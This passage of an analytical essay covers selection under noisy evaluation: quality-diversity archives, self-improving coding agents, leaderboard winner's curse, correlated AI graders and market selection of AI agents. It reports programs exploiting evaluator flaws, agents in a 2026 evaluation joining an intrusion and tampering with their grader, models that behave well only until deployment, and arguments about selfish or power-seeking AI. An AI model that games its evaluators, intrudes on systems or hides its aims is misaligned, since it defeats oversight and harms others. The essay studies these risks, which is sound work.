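Noise can also put candidates in the wrong cell. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sensor that mistakes a four-legged gait for a three-legged one. If the four-legged gait is faster than any real three-legged gait, it takes their cell, and the archive loses three-legged gaits. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) cites an earlier finding that MAP-Elites favours candidates whose measured behaviour varies a lot, because they land in several cells. A policy that randomises could benefit from this even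 if randomising never improved its score.

### Which remedies work

Flageat and Cully compared MAP-Elites with several remedies in 1,120 runs on four simulated robot tasks, with budgets ranging from 256 to 16,384 evaluations per generation. Because the recorded scores were unreliable, they tested each final elite another 512 times, rebuilt the archive from the medians and added up its scores.

MAP-Elites did worse than the methods that kept re-testing their elites (p < 0.00005). On a walking task, it also did worse than a version that tried only random candidates and never built on its elites (p < 0.01). Flageat and Cully explain that MAP-Elites tests similar candidates repeatedly until one scores well by chance.

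The obvious remedy, testing every candidate several times before it can enter the archive, was disappointing. With the smallest budget, it did worse than ordinary MAP-Elites. Repeated testing reduces the number of new candidates and rejects unreliable early policies that could have led to better ones.

In the 2025 comparison, every method had 1,024 evaluations per generation. The table gives the settings and results.

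| Method | Tests before entry | Candidates kept per cell | Later tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 1 | 1 | None | Among the worst on every task |
| Repeated tests at entry | 32 | 1 | None | Good with noisy features, poor exploration on harder tasks |
| Archive-sampling | 2 | 2 | All kept candidates, every generation | Among the best, but too expensive for two tasks |
| Adaptive sampling | 1 | 8 | When a newcomer challenges an elite | Good on a simple robot arm, weak on complex tasks |
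| Deep-Grid | 1 | 32 | None, but any newcomer can replace an old candidate | Strong unless the features were very noisy |
| Extract-ME | 2 | 8 | A quarter of all evaluations | Matched the best method on every task and beat all others on the hardest |

Flageat and colleagues also added re-testing to a method that improves candidates with policy gradients. The modified method did better than the original on all three tasks, using 96 new candidates and 32 re-tests per generation where the original used 128 new candidates.

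The timing of the tests should matter even more when tests share the same random draw. If one draw lasts for a whole generation, all 32 tests at entry use it, and the risky policy can enter with an average of 5. Tests in later generations would use new draws and pull that average towards 0.5. This is a prediction from the rules of the methods, because none of these experiments included shared draws.

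Judging the archives by medians also departs from expected return. Flageat and Cully found that medians and averages had similar errors on their tasks, but the two could rank policies differently where rewards are rare and large.

### When an archive works as a hedge

An archive can still protect against a change that nobody selected for. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) built archives for a six-legged robot before it was damaged. The features were the proportions of time each leg touched the ground. With five levels for each leg, the search filled about 13,000 of the 15,625 cells with different gaits.

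The researchers then damaged the robot, for example by removing one or two legs. When its speed dropped, the robot tried a promising gait from the archive, measured the result, and used it to revise its predictions for similar gaits. It repeated this until a gait reached at least 90 percent of the best speed it still predicted for any other.

Recovery took a median of about one minute and eight trials. In the four damaged conditions, the median speed after recovery was between 0.17 and 0.24 metres per second, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for a standard hand-designed gait. A similar search over all 36 gait settings, without the archive, found no gait that worked.

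When the robot lost a leg, most of the gaits that had been fast no longer worked, and the successful ones were mainly those that had used that leg least. The robot recovered about as well when Cully and colleagues chose six features at random from 63 as when they used features related to the damage, so the designers did not need to predict which part would break.

This protection requires the whole archive and a way to search it. If a manufacturer installed only the fastest gait in every robot, a shared defect in one leg could disable them all, however diverse the archive had been during development. The change must also leave some cells usable, which it would not if every gait depended on a battery that failed.

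Bet hedging, by contrast, commits some members of a lineage to the less likely outcome in advance. The robot can use its fastest gait until something breaks. Switching after a failure raises its expected return, so an expected-return maximiser with the same archive would also switch. However, the robot can switch only if it survives the first failure. If a bad outcome destroys every copy, a stored alternative helps only if someone has kept it elsewhere and can make new copies.

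### Systems that evolve programs and agents

Some systems now combine an archive with a language model that writes the new candidates. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that proposes changes to a program, scores the result automatically and stores it in a database for later use. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known in the previous 56 years.

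The database combines ideas from MAP-Elites with *islands*, separate populations that occasionally exchange candidates. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out that DeepMind has published no further details, but OpenEvolve, an open-source version, keeps a grid on each island and replaces a program only with a higher-scoring one.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to coding agents that rewrite their own code. Each agent is a program built around a fixed language model. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent.

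The next table applies the five questions to both kinds of system.

| Question | OpenEvolve and similar systems | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| What does the process copy or drop? | Programs | Coding agents |
| Which luck do candidates share? | Whatever the user's evaluator keeps fixed | The choice of test tasks |
| Do results enter linearly? | No, any higher score replaces a lower one | Roughly, since the chance of becoming a parent rises with the average score |
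| How often does the luck change? | It depends on the evaluator | The main test tasks stay the same for all 80 rounds |
| Can an option disappear for good? | Yes, if a better program takes its cell and no copy survives elsewhere | Only if the new agent fails to run or cannot edit code |

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a bad score makes an agent less likely to become a parent but never removes it from the archive. The selection rule also favours agents with few children. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping an archive worked better than always modifying the latest agent, and two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents. The benefit came from keeping unpromising starting points available. The environment did not change, so the conditions were not good for hedging.

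According to *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026), OpenEvolve chooses parents mainly from a list of top scorers, with some random exploration, and uses its grid only to give the language model extra examples. By default, the system in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) keeps only 10 programs in its archive and up to 25 on its islands, far fewer than the robot's 13,000 gaits. Diversity does help the search. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system needed MAP-Elites to surpass AlphaEvolve's results, and that too much exchange between islands made the programs less diverse.

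Lucky scores are a more realistic concern than hedging, but how much they matter depends on the task. For matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues ran each program with several random seeds and scored it by its best result and by how many seeds reached that result. This rewards a program that gets very good results, even if only rarely, which suits a task where one correct answer is enough, as with pass@k.

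Candidates do not always face the same test, either. In many of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, each new program started from the best construction found so far. Later programs could therefore score higher partly because they started from a better construction.

The Darwin Gödel Machine gives every agent the same tasks, but gives some agents more of them. On SWE-bench, each agent first attempts 10 tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. Only agents that solve over 40 percent of these 60 tasks and rank in the top two continue until they have attempted 200. For an agent that solves half of all tasks, the standard error from chance alone is about 6.5 percentage points on 60 tasks and 3.5 on 200.

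Results on a second benchmark, Polyglot, suggest that selection inflated the scores. The best agent solved 38.0 percent of the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7 percent of the full benchmark, while the original agent solved 14.0 and 14.2 percent. The search may have favoured agents that suited those 50 tasks or were lucky on them, and more rounds with the same tasks would not correct this.

The strict replacement rule remains in use in 2026. *RankEvolve* (2026) applies it to programs that search for documents. *GAE* (2026), on scientific discovery, notes that the rule guarantees that the archive's total score never falls. When evaluations are noisy, this guarantee covers only the recorded scores, so the archive's real quality can still decline. A score can also be too high because a program has exploited a flaw in the evaluator. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with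 Coding Agents* (2026) adds a second agent that looks for such programs and rejects them. If that agent repeatedly misses the same exploit, the exploit can spread just as a lucky score can.

Lo and Zhao classify AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE², a 2026 research agent that modifies its own code, as examples of agent-directed evolution. In their model, all copies share each draw, as in the 80/20 case. The agents generate several variants of themselves and keep the one an evaluator scores highest. If the evaluator rewards the wrong target, generating more variants only makes the agents reach that target faster. Natural selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but perhaps slowly.

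A benchmark that averages success would be such an evaluator in the 80/20 case, because it favours always taking the first action. The archive's rules would not make the search account for shared draws that eliminate the copies that chose wrongly.

Two successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine change what a developer needs to check. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of a *clade*, an agent together with its descendants. Selection then acts on something closer to a lineage, but hedging would still gain nothing unless the measure compounded results over rounds with shared luck. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that another successor, Hyperagents, can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. Zhang and colleagues had kept the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive outside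 the agents' control. If agents could also rewrite those rules, the answers to the five questions could change during a run.

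## Choosing which model to release

Training usually leaves a developer with more than one candidate model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common situation in which the final candidates perform about equally well overall but excel at different tasks. A clear lead on a public leaderboard can then settle the choice. This choice is another outer loop, in which the developer picks one model for every user. Its rules may differ from those of the training that produced the candidates.

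A developer makes several such choices between starting a training run and retiring a model. At each stage, a single random draw can affect all the candidates or copies.

| Choice | What the developer keeps or drops | Luck that the candidates or copies share | When the luck changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which runs to continue | Training runs | The reward model, if all runs use the same one | With a new reward model |
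| Which checkpoint to keep | Saved versions of one run's parameters | The validation questions | With new questions |
| Which finalist to prefer | Whole models | The benchmarks and graders | With a new benchmark or grader |
| Whether to release | One model for all users | The safety standard in force | With a new standard |
| Whether to withdraw | Every copy of the model | An incident or a regulator's decision | At any time |

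Shared draws alone don't make release decisions favour hedging. Benchmarks average over many questions, so in the 80/20 case a mixed policy scores between the two pure policies, as it does in population-based training, and mixing gives a candidate no advantage. A more immediate problem is that a model may be chosen because it scored well by luck.

### The winner's curse

When a model is chosen because it has the highest of many noisy scores, that score tends to overstate its quality. Auction theorists call this the *winner's curse*. It also occurs in a MAP-Elites archive, where some elites hold their place because of a lucky evaluation.

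For example, a model that solves 79 percent of all tasks of some kind will score 79 percent on average on a random set of 500, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. If a developer tests 27 equally good candidates and their errors are independent, the highest score will overstate that candidate's true success rate by 3.6 points on average. Testing them all on the same 500 tasks reduces this excess, because an easy set of tasks raises every score without changing the ranking. If the candidates' errors have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it to 1.8 points.

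Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect on public leaderboards. They drew many random samples of a benchmark's tasks, picked the top model in each sample, and measured how far its score there exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then rescaled this excess to the benchmark's full size and subtracted it from the top score. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, two models shared the lead at 79.2 percent, and the correction lowered this to 78.3. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than the correction. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

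On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance variation in the votes can explain the gap. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers had submitted their own models to the leaderboard, as they acknowledge.

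Luck in training adds to the luck in voting that the test with identical models measures. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, trained two graders from the same model with the same method but different random seeds. The graders' errors had a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.39, so retraining with a new seed changed many of the mistakes. Each additional run gives a developer another chance to find a model whose strengths happen to suit the benchmark.

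Variants of one model are usually more alike than unrelated models, which limits the curse. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that picking the best of 27 related variants calls for the same correction as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly the variants' scores correlate. They also examined 394 claims from an older leaderboard that one provider's model was better than the next provider's, and found that in 391 of them the difference was too small to be statistically reliable even if nobody had tested hidden variants. On a crowded leaderboard, noise can therefore matter more than hidden testing.

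Despite the curse, the top scorer is still the best choice if all the scores are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the candidates. The curse can mislead a developer when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose ten candidates have a true quality of 80 and score errors with a standard deviation of 1, while ten others have a true quality of 79 and errors with a standard deviation of 3. The best score averages 81.5 in the first group and 83.6 in the second, so the developer will usually pick one of the worse candidates. Population-based training has the same bias towards noisier scores when learners copy the single best scorer.

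A developer can choose the winner on one half of the tasks and measure its quality on the other half. Xu and colleagues used such splits to check their correction, which reduced the error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points, averaged over their benchmarks. The correction applies to a position in the ranking, whichever model holds it, so the developer can't use it to decide which of two close candidates is better. Deciding that requires more tasks, and halving the expected excess in the winner's score requires about four times as many.

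The same problem affects systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote four new versions of an instruction in each round, and the loop selected the one that scored highest on a test set. The improvement was smaller on fresh questions than on the test set, by about as much as the noise in the scores implied. Every round used the same test set, so an unrepresentative question could influence the choice repeatedly.

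### Graders that make the same mistakes

Testing on more tasks doesn't correct a grader's systematic mistakes. Developers often use language models as graders, and several graders help only if their errors differ. If n graders' errors have an average correlation of ρ, together they are about as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent graders. This is the variance formula for episodes that share draws, applied to graders. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each graded 91 to 93 percent of a set of comparisons correctly, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that adding graders beyond five brought almost no benefit.

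*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models and found that shared errors were widespread. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

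Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a grader overrates models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrates stronger models, because it rejects correct answers to questions that it gets wrong. Overrating was especially strong for models from the grader's own company or family. A developer that grades new candidates with its previous model may therefore favour those that repeat that model's mistakes.

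Whether models agree too much depends on what their agreement is compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will agree more often than chance predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, even if nothing else connects them. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, which they measured using the errors of a separate group of models. The average correlation among leading graders hardly changed on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another, so difficulty explained little of the correlation on these datasets.

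A more varied panel gives more independent evidence but not always better decisions. Adding five smaller open-weight models to six leading ones raised the effective number of graders from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5 percent of the time, while the vote of the three leading models from different companies was right 93.3 percent of the time.

Using several models also gives less protection when the models share errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's (2021) result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still reduce overall welfare, because the failures coincide. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen language model to shortlist the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20 percent of applicants were on no shortlist, compared with 0.3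 percent if the employers had ranked applicants independently at random. A developer that releases several models as a hedge may likewise get less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

### Two kinds of common fate

After release, one set of parameters determines how millions of copies behave. Whether mixing protects those copies depends on what people remove after a bad result.

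Suppose a developer runs many agents, each with its own memory and settings, and occasionally keeps only those that met the current standard. The standard sometimes rewards completing a task and sometimes obeying a conflicting rule. This is the 80/20 case, so mixing protects the lineage, provided the agents don't all run on one unchanged model.

One copy's violation can also remove the whole model, for example when a regulator halts it or the operator withdraws that version. If each of M copies independently breaks the rule with probability f, the model survives with probability

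(1 − f)^M.

If one violation removes every copy, 100 copies that each have a 1 percent chance of violation have a 37 percent chance of survival. A million copies have the same chance of survival if each has a one-in-a-million chance of violation. To give a million copies a 99 percent chance of survival, f, the chance that each copy commits a violation, must be no more than about one in 100 million. Any increase in f lowers survival, so this kind of removal favours a strict prohibition. Mixing saved a lineage when copies were removed individually, but it endangers every copy when they are removed together.

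Shared luck has the opposite effect here too. If the 100 copies always break the rule together or not at all, the model survives with probability 1 − f, which is 99 percent instead of 37 percent.

Brennan and colleagues report that in the summer of 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators also recorded agents refusing or showing restraint. Removing only the participants would have left about 500 agents, while withdrawing the models they ran on would have removed all 1,200, including those that had refused.

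Brennan and colleagues compare ways of building such a rule into an agent. In their model, the agent records which action people rewarded in a given situation, and takes the forbidden action as often as it was rewarded in that record. The designer can start the record with one imaginary round that rewarded the forbidden action and any number that rewarded obeying the rule. The larger this number, the more slowly experience changes the agent's behaviour, and an infinite number makes the prohibition absolute.

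The next table gives the chance that a deployment of 100 copies survives 139 encounters with the situation. In the middle column, people never reward the forbidden action, and a single violation ends the deployment. In the last column, people reward it in 5 percent of encounters, and only copies that took the rewarded action survive. The operator then restores the number of copies to 100, unless none are left.

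| Imaginary rounds that rewarded obeying | The rule is always right | The rule is wrong in 5% of encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.01% | 92% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Infinite (absolute prohibition) | 100% | 0.1% |

The expected number of violations keeps growing, though more and more slowly, so no finite number of imaginary rounds protects the deployment forever. But if the rule is wrong in 5 percent of encounters, a prohibition lasts only 20 encounters on average.

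The last column assumes that people discard every copy that obeyed the rule when they wanted the task done. Real customers are probably more forgiving of a refusal. Under the earlier formula for nonfatal mistakes, a large lineage grows fastest by always obeying the rule if just 5 percent of the copies that wrongly refuse survive. A prohibition seems safer when a violation can end the whole deployment and a mistaken refusal eliminates only some copies.

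A policy that never takes the forbidden action is compatible with expected utility, since it doesn't randomise between actions. But it may not maximise the expected return measured in training. If a copy gets a higher score in its own episode by breaking the rule, ordinary training rewards breaking it, because that score doesn't include what the other copies lose when the developer withdraws the model. Withdrawing the whole model can therefore select against policies that maximise each copy's return without selecting for policies that violate expected utility.

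### Whether there are enough releases

The growth-rate argument for a precise mixture needs many rounds, each with a new draw. In the 80/20 case, a lineage that takes the first action 80 percent of the time grows faster than one that takes it 87 percent of the time by roughly 0.02 nats (units of natural logarithm) per round. At that rate, the faster lineage needs about 115 rounds (ln 10 / 0.02) to become ten times as large as the other. After ten rounds, the slower lineage is ahead 38 percent of the time.

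Developers release far fewer models than that. Singh and colleagues counted 243 public models from 42 providers on Chatbot Arena between January 2024 and April 2025, or about six per provider in 16 months. At that rate, a provider would need more than 26 years to release 115 models, and one that released models five times as fast would need about five years. Both estimates may be too low, because models released together may face the same standards and so count as one round. If each new leader on SWE-bench Verified counted as a round, 115 rounds would take almost nine years at the 2025 pace.

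Developers choose between checkpoints much more often, but these choices involve no new draw if the benchmark stays the same. Developers may also change the data and the training method between releases, which could easily erase a difference of a few percentage points in how often the model takes each action.

Selection acts much faster on large differences. If each of a model's million copies has a one in 100,000 chance of a violation in a given round, and any violation removes the model, it has about a 0.005 percent chance of surviving that round. Selection against violations could therefore act at once. However, withdrawing a model doesn't remove the training procedure that produced it, so a replacement trained in the same way may well break the rule too.

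### Selection by behaviour and the developer's foresight

A model's behaviour before release may not show how it will act afterwards. This is a central point of the behavioral selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris proposed in 2025 and Mallen restated in a later post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. In their account, *cognitive patterns* are the processes inside an AI system that drive its actions, and training favours patterns that lead to their own selection. Patterns with different aims would fit this description. One might seek reward or influence in deployment for its own sake, another might seek to reach deployment in order to pursue some other long-term goal, and a third might be a collection of narrower aims that happened to fit the training tasks.

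These patterns can produce the same behaviour in training but very different behaviour in deployment. If evaluations resemble training, a developer that releases the candidate with the highest average score cannot tell them apart either. The released model may therefore fail to maximise expected return in new situations, even though both training and the release decision favoured it. Mallen and Shlegeris's model does not predict that such a system would violate expected utility. Mallen concedes that the post leaves out the effects of reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of an AI system's motivations.

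One objection to the whole comparison with evolution is that developers can think ahead. Natural selection responds only to draws that occur, whereas a developer can consider a bad draw that hasn't happened. A developer can also retest a candidate whose score looks lucky, restore an old checkpoint, or keep a second, different model ready. With accurate enough information, the developer could choose for expected return even after seeing only one history, or hedge on purpose even if no candidate has a mixed policy. The released behaviour would then depend more on the developer's aims than on past growth rates.

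The objection is strong where the developer can measure the luck. Xu and colleagues' correction accounts for luck in which tasks were sampled, but it can't reveal that the benchmark measures the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao found that when the benchmark does measure the wrong thing, a larger search only reaches the wrong behaviour sooner. Yang and Chen note that their correction does not cover candidates that a developer creates in response to benchmark results. They suggest testing the chosen model on independent data, which separates the evaluation from the selection.

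Rare violations are the hardest to predict before release. If a model commits no violations in 3,000 independent tests, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that its violation probability is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, a million copies making one decision each would commit about 1,000 violations. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100 million, the developer would need about 300 million tests without a violation, under conditions that match those after release.

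## Competition after release

Once a model is on the market, its developer no longer decides alone how common it becomes. Customers switch between models, companies spend revenue on more computing power, and some AI agents may control money they can invest. Each of these processes can make one policy more common than another, but they differ in what multiplies and in which chance events affect all copies of a policy at once.

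### Instances, customers and revenue

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a second paper on AI evolution, measures population in units of computing power, each enough to run one copy of a reference model. The revenue and attention that one copy earns can support more copies. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts about three months to a year.

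Revenue selects for a policy only to the extent that the next model inherits that policy. A company can spend what one model earns on a successor that behaves differently, and competitors can copy a successful feature without copying the model that had it.

When customers each judge their own instance of a model on their own tasks, each judgment is a separate draw. In the 80/20 case, a model that always takes the likelier action satisfies 80 percent of its customers in every round, and one that matches its choices to the probabilities satisfies 68 percent. If satisfied customers bring in new ones at the same rate for both models, the first model's customer base grows about 18 percent relative to the second's each round, and no single round eliminates it.

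A rule imposed by a large platform affects every instance on that platform at once. In the partial-sharing model, there was still some reason to mix when only one draw in ten was shared, but only if nearly all the copies that chose wrongly disappeared. If a model banned from one platform keeps a quarter of its business through others, there is no reason to mix, even if every draw is shared. A new law can affect more instances than a platform rule because it covers every platform in a country, but a model sold in several countries may still keep part of its business.

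A market crash is also a shared event, but it gives a reason to hedge only if the behaviour that does better in normal years does worse in a crash. For example, bold investment advice might attract clients in most years and lose nearly all of them in a crash.

### Wealth that an agent controls

Wealth differs from customers or instances because an agent with $100 can stake $20 and keep the rest, while a copy in the 80/20 case has to commit entirely to one action.

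John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 how much of its wealth a gambler should stake to make it grow fastest. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and pays even odds. An agent that stakes a share b of its wealth on heads in every round multiplies its wealth by 1 + b when it wins and by 1 − b when it loses, so its growth rate is

g(b) = 0.6 log(1 + b) + 0.4 log(1 − b).

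The slope is zero when 0.6(1 − b) = 0.4(1 + b), which gives b = 0.2. Staking 20 percent yields 0.020 nats of growth per round, enough to double the agent's wealth about every 34 rounds. The table compares this stake with three others and gives wealth as a multiple of the starting amount.

| Share staked | Average factor per round | Growth rate per round | Average wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
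|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.02 | 0.015 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 1.04 | 0.020 | 51 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 1.08 | −0.002 | 2,200 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 1.20 | minus infinity | 83 million | 0 |

An agent that maximises expected wealth stakes everything in every round. It has the highest expected wealth after every round, but it goes bankrupt after two or three rounds on average. Competition for wealth can therefore select strongly against maximising expected return. But it doesn't select for violations of expected utility in this example, because the Kelly bettor maximises the expected logarithm of its own wealth. Every copy can stake the same 20 percent, so no copy needs to randomise.

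Whether independent luck averages out across copies depends on whether each copy keeps its own winnings. Suppose 1,000 copies start with $1 each, and each stakes everything on its own coin. If the copies keep their winnings in separate accounts and keep staking everything, 40 percent of those still solvent go bankrupt in each round, and after 14 rounds probably none or one is left. If an operator instead uses the winnings to start new copies with $1 each, the number of copies grows by about 20 percent per round, and staking everything is the best policy. If all the copies share one coin, the first tails bankrupts them all under either arrangement.

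### Which investors survive in a market

Lawrence Blume and David Easley asked in 1992 whether a market would remove investors who don't maximise growth. In their model, traders divide their wealth among assets that each pay out in only one state of the world. All reinvest the same fraction of their wealth and differ only in how they divide it among the assets.

In the 80/20 case, the model has one asset for each state. When a state occurs, the traders divide its asset's payout in proportion to what each invested in it. The ratio of two traders' wealth is therefore multiplied by the ratio of the fractions of their wealth they put into that asset, whatever the prices were. The same arithmetic applies to the growing lineage. A trader who divides wealth 80/20 eventually owns almost everything when the others follow different fixed divisions. That trader behaves like an expected-utility maximiser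 with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs.

Other expected-utility maximisers can lose their wealth even if their beliefs are correct. Suppose both assets cost the same and the true odds are 80/20 in favour of the first. A trader who knows the odds and has square-root utility puts 94 percent of their wealth into the first asset, which lowers logarithmic growth by 0.115 per round compared with the best division. A trader with logarithmic utility who wrongly believes the odds are 85/15 puts in 85 percent, which lowers growth by only 0.009. At these prices, the mistaken trader's wealth grows faster in the long run.

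Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, reached a different conclusion by letting traders decide how much to save. They also assumed complete markets, in which traders can buy consumption in advance for every possible course of events. Each trader buys until the marginal utility of the purchase, discounted for delay and weighted by its perceived probability, is proportional to its price. Because all traders face the same prices, dividing one trader's condition by another's gives

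u₁′(c₁) / u₂′(c₂) = constant × (β₂/β₁)^t × P₂(h)/P₁(h).

Here h is what has happened over t rounds, c is a trader's consumption after h, u′(c) is the utility of a little more consumption, β measures patience, and P(h) is the probability the trader had given to h. Suppose the traders are equally patient, the second has correct beliefs, and the first is persistently wrong. The ratio of probabilities then grows without limit. Total consumption is bounded, so the left side can keep growing only if the first trader's consumption shrinks towards zero. The curvature of the utility functions affects how fast this happens, but not which trader it happens to.

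Patience can make up for mistaken beliefs. In the 80/20 case, a trader loses 0.009 per round by believing the odds are 85/15 and gains 0.010 by having a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.98. The more patient trader with the wrong belief therefore outlasts the less patient one with the right belief.

The results differ mainly because of saving. When all traders save at the same fixed rate, only how they divide their wealth among assets affects its growth, so risk attitude matters. When traders choose their savings in complete markets, they save and invest according to a single lifetime plan. Blume and Easley also showed in 2006 that traders with accurate beliefs can disappear when markets are incomplete. In an economy that grows without limit, the argument from bounded consumption does not apply, and risk attitude can matter again.

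The later theorems offer no guarantee for an agent that maximises expected return, either. They assume that extra consumption is worth less the more a trader already has, and that its marginal value approaches infinity as consumption approaches zero. An agent with linear utility meets neither condition.

An AI trading agent probably resembles the 1992 traders more closely. Its owner usually decides how much money to withdraw, and the agent can't easily insure itself against being switched off. But violating expected utility gives a trader no advantage in either version of the theory. A trader who wants the benefits of an 80/20 split can buy both assets.

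### Trained caution under competition

If agents compete by accumulating wealth, too much caution is also a disadvantage. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, recommends that developers try to give AI systems the utility function 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth and α sets the degree of caution. An agent with this function turns down the same gambles whether it is rich or poor. The aim is to make even a misaligned system prefer a modest, reliable payment to an uncertain attempt to seize power.

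For α = 0.01 and wealth in dollars, such an agent stakes about $20 on each toss of Kelly's coin, however much it owns. It gains about $4 per round on average, so its wealth grows linearly. Starting with $1,000, this cautious agent typically has about $2,200 after 300 rounds, while a Kelly bettor has about $420,000. If they competed for wealth, the cautious agent would end up with almost none of the total, even though neither agent violates expected utility.

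*Risk-Averse AIs* regards slow growth as a benefit, because an agent that invests little in risky assets is unlikely to grow rich enough to take control gradually. Developers facing competition may not have to remove this caution. A company cares how an agent handles the company's money, and it can pay the agent in a way that encourages bolder decisions with that money. Hedge funds already do this with traders who are cautious about their own wealth.

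This separation might not last. If bolder systems earn more despite such payment schemes, developers who copy the most profitable systems will gradually drop the cautious ones. Later training for capability could also reward a different attitude to risk, a danger that *Risk-Averse AIs* raises for one of its training methods. Both pressures change how cautious an agent is without requiring it to violate the independence axiom.

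### Wild and domesticated AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues more broadly that competition will favour selfish AI whatever individual developers want. His premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. In his account, companies and armed forces hand over decisions to AI agents because rivals that do so gain an advantage. Over time they check the agents less, and agents with weaker constraints spread.

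Hendrycks argues that agents with looser constraints will generally outperform stricter ones because they have more options. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that a strictly law-abiding agent can, and it can also break the law when that looks profitable and safe. Less altruistic systems could therefore displace altruistic ones built by other developers.

This argument is about which behaviour earns more, and an ordinary expected-return maximiser would also use a profitable extra option. Shared punishment complicates the argument, because one discovered violation can lead to the removal of every copy of a model. Suppose breaking the law makes a lineage grow 10 percent faster per round but brings a 1 percent chance per round of a ban that removes every copy. The lineage will eventually disappear, but about half of such lineages survive 69 rounds, and by then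 they are about 700 times as large as a law-abiding rival that started at the same size. Theorems about the long run therefore offer little reassurance if the lineage does harm before it disappears.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection: systems vary, they differ in success, and successors inherit some of their traits. Dog breeding also meets these conditions, and it has often produced obedience and low aggression. They argue that Hendrycks establishes selection in this broad sense but then relies on what blind selection tends to produce. When people decide which animals or systems reproduce, the result depends on what those people want.

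Boudry and Friederich call such systems domesticated, but domesticated systems can still be dangerous. A military, for example, could breed lethal systems while fully controlling their reproduction. Market competition does not necessarily reward danger. Aviation became safer under competition because passengers cared about accidents, regulators set standards, and airlines with poor security could suffer severe losses. Boudry and Friederich cite Pan Am, whose security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy.

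The comparison with breeding is weaker where people can't see what they are selecting. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has a wider range of uses than aircraft or nuclear reactors and that its inner workings are harder to understand, but they reply that breeders knew nothing of genes either. However, they also mention that breeding experiments sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, so control over reproduction doesn't guarantee control over the result. Unlike potatoes, AI agents can also tamper with the tests used to evaluate them. Lo and Zhao report that in the 2026 OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

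Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system with enough understanding of its situation might behave well just to pass selection, but they object that this explanation assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers effectively selecting against it. Their objection does not rule out that ordinary training could produce the first selfish system, which would be just as dangerous.

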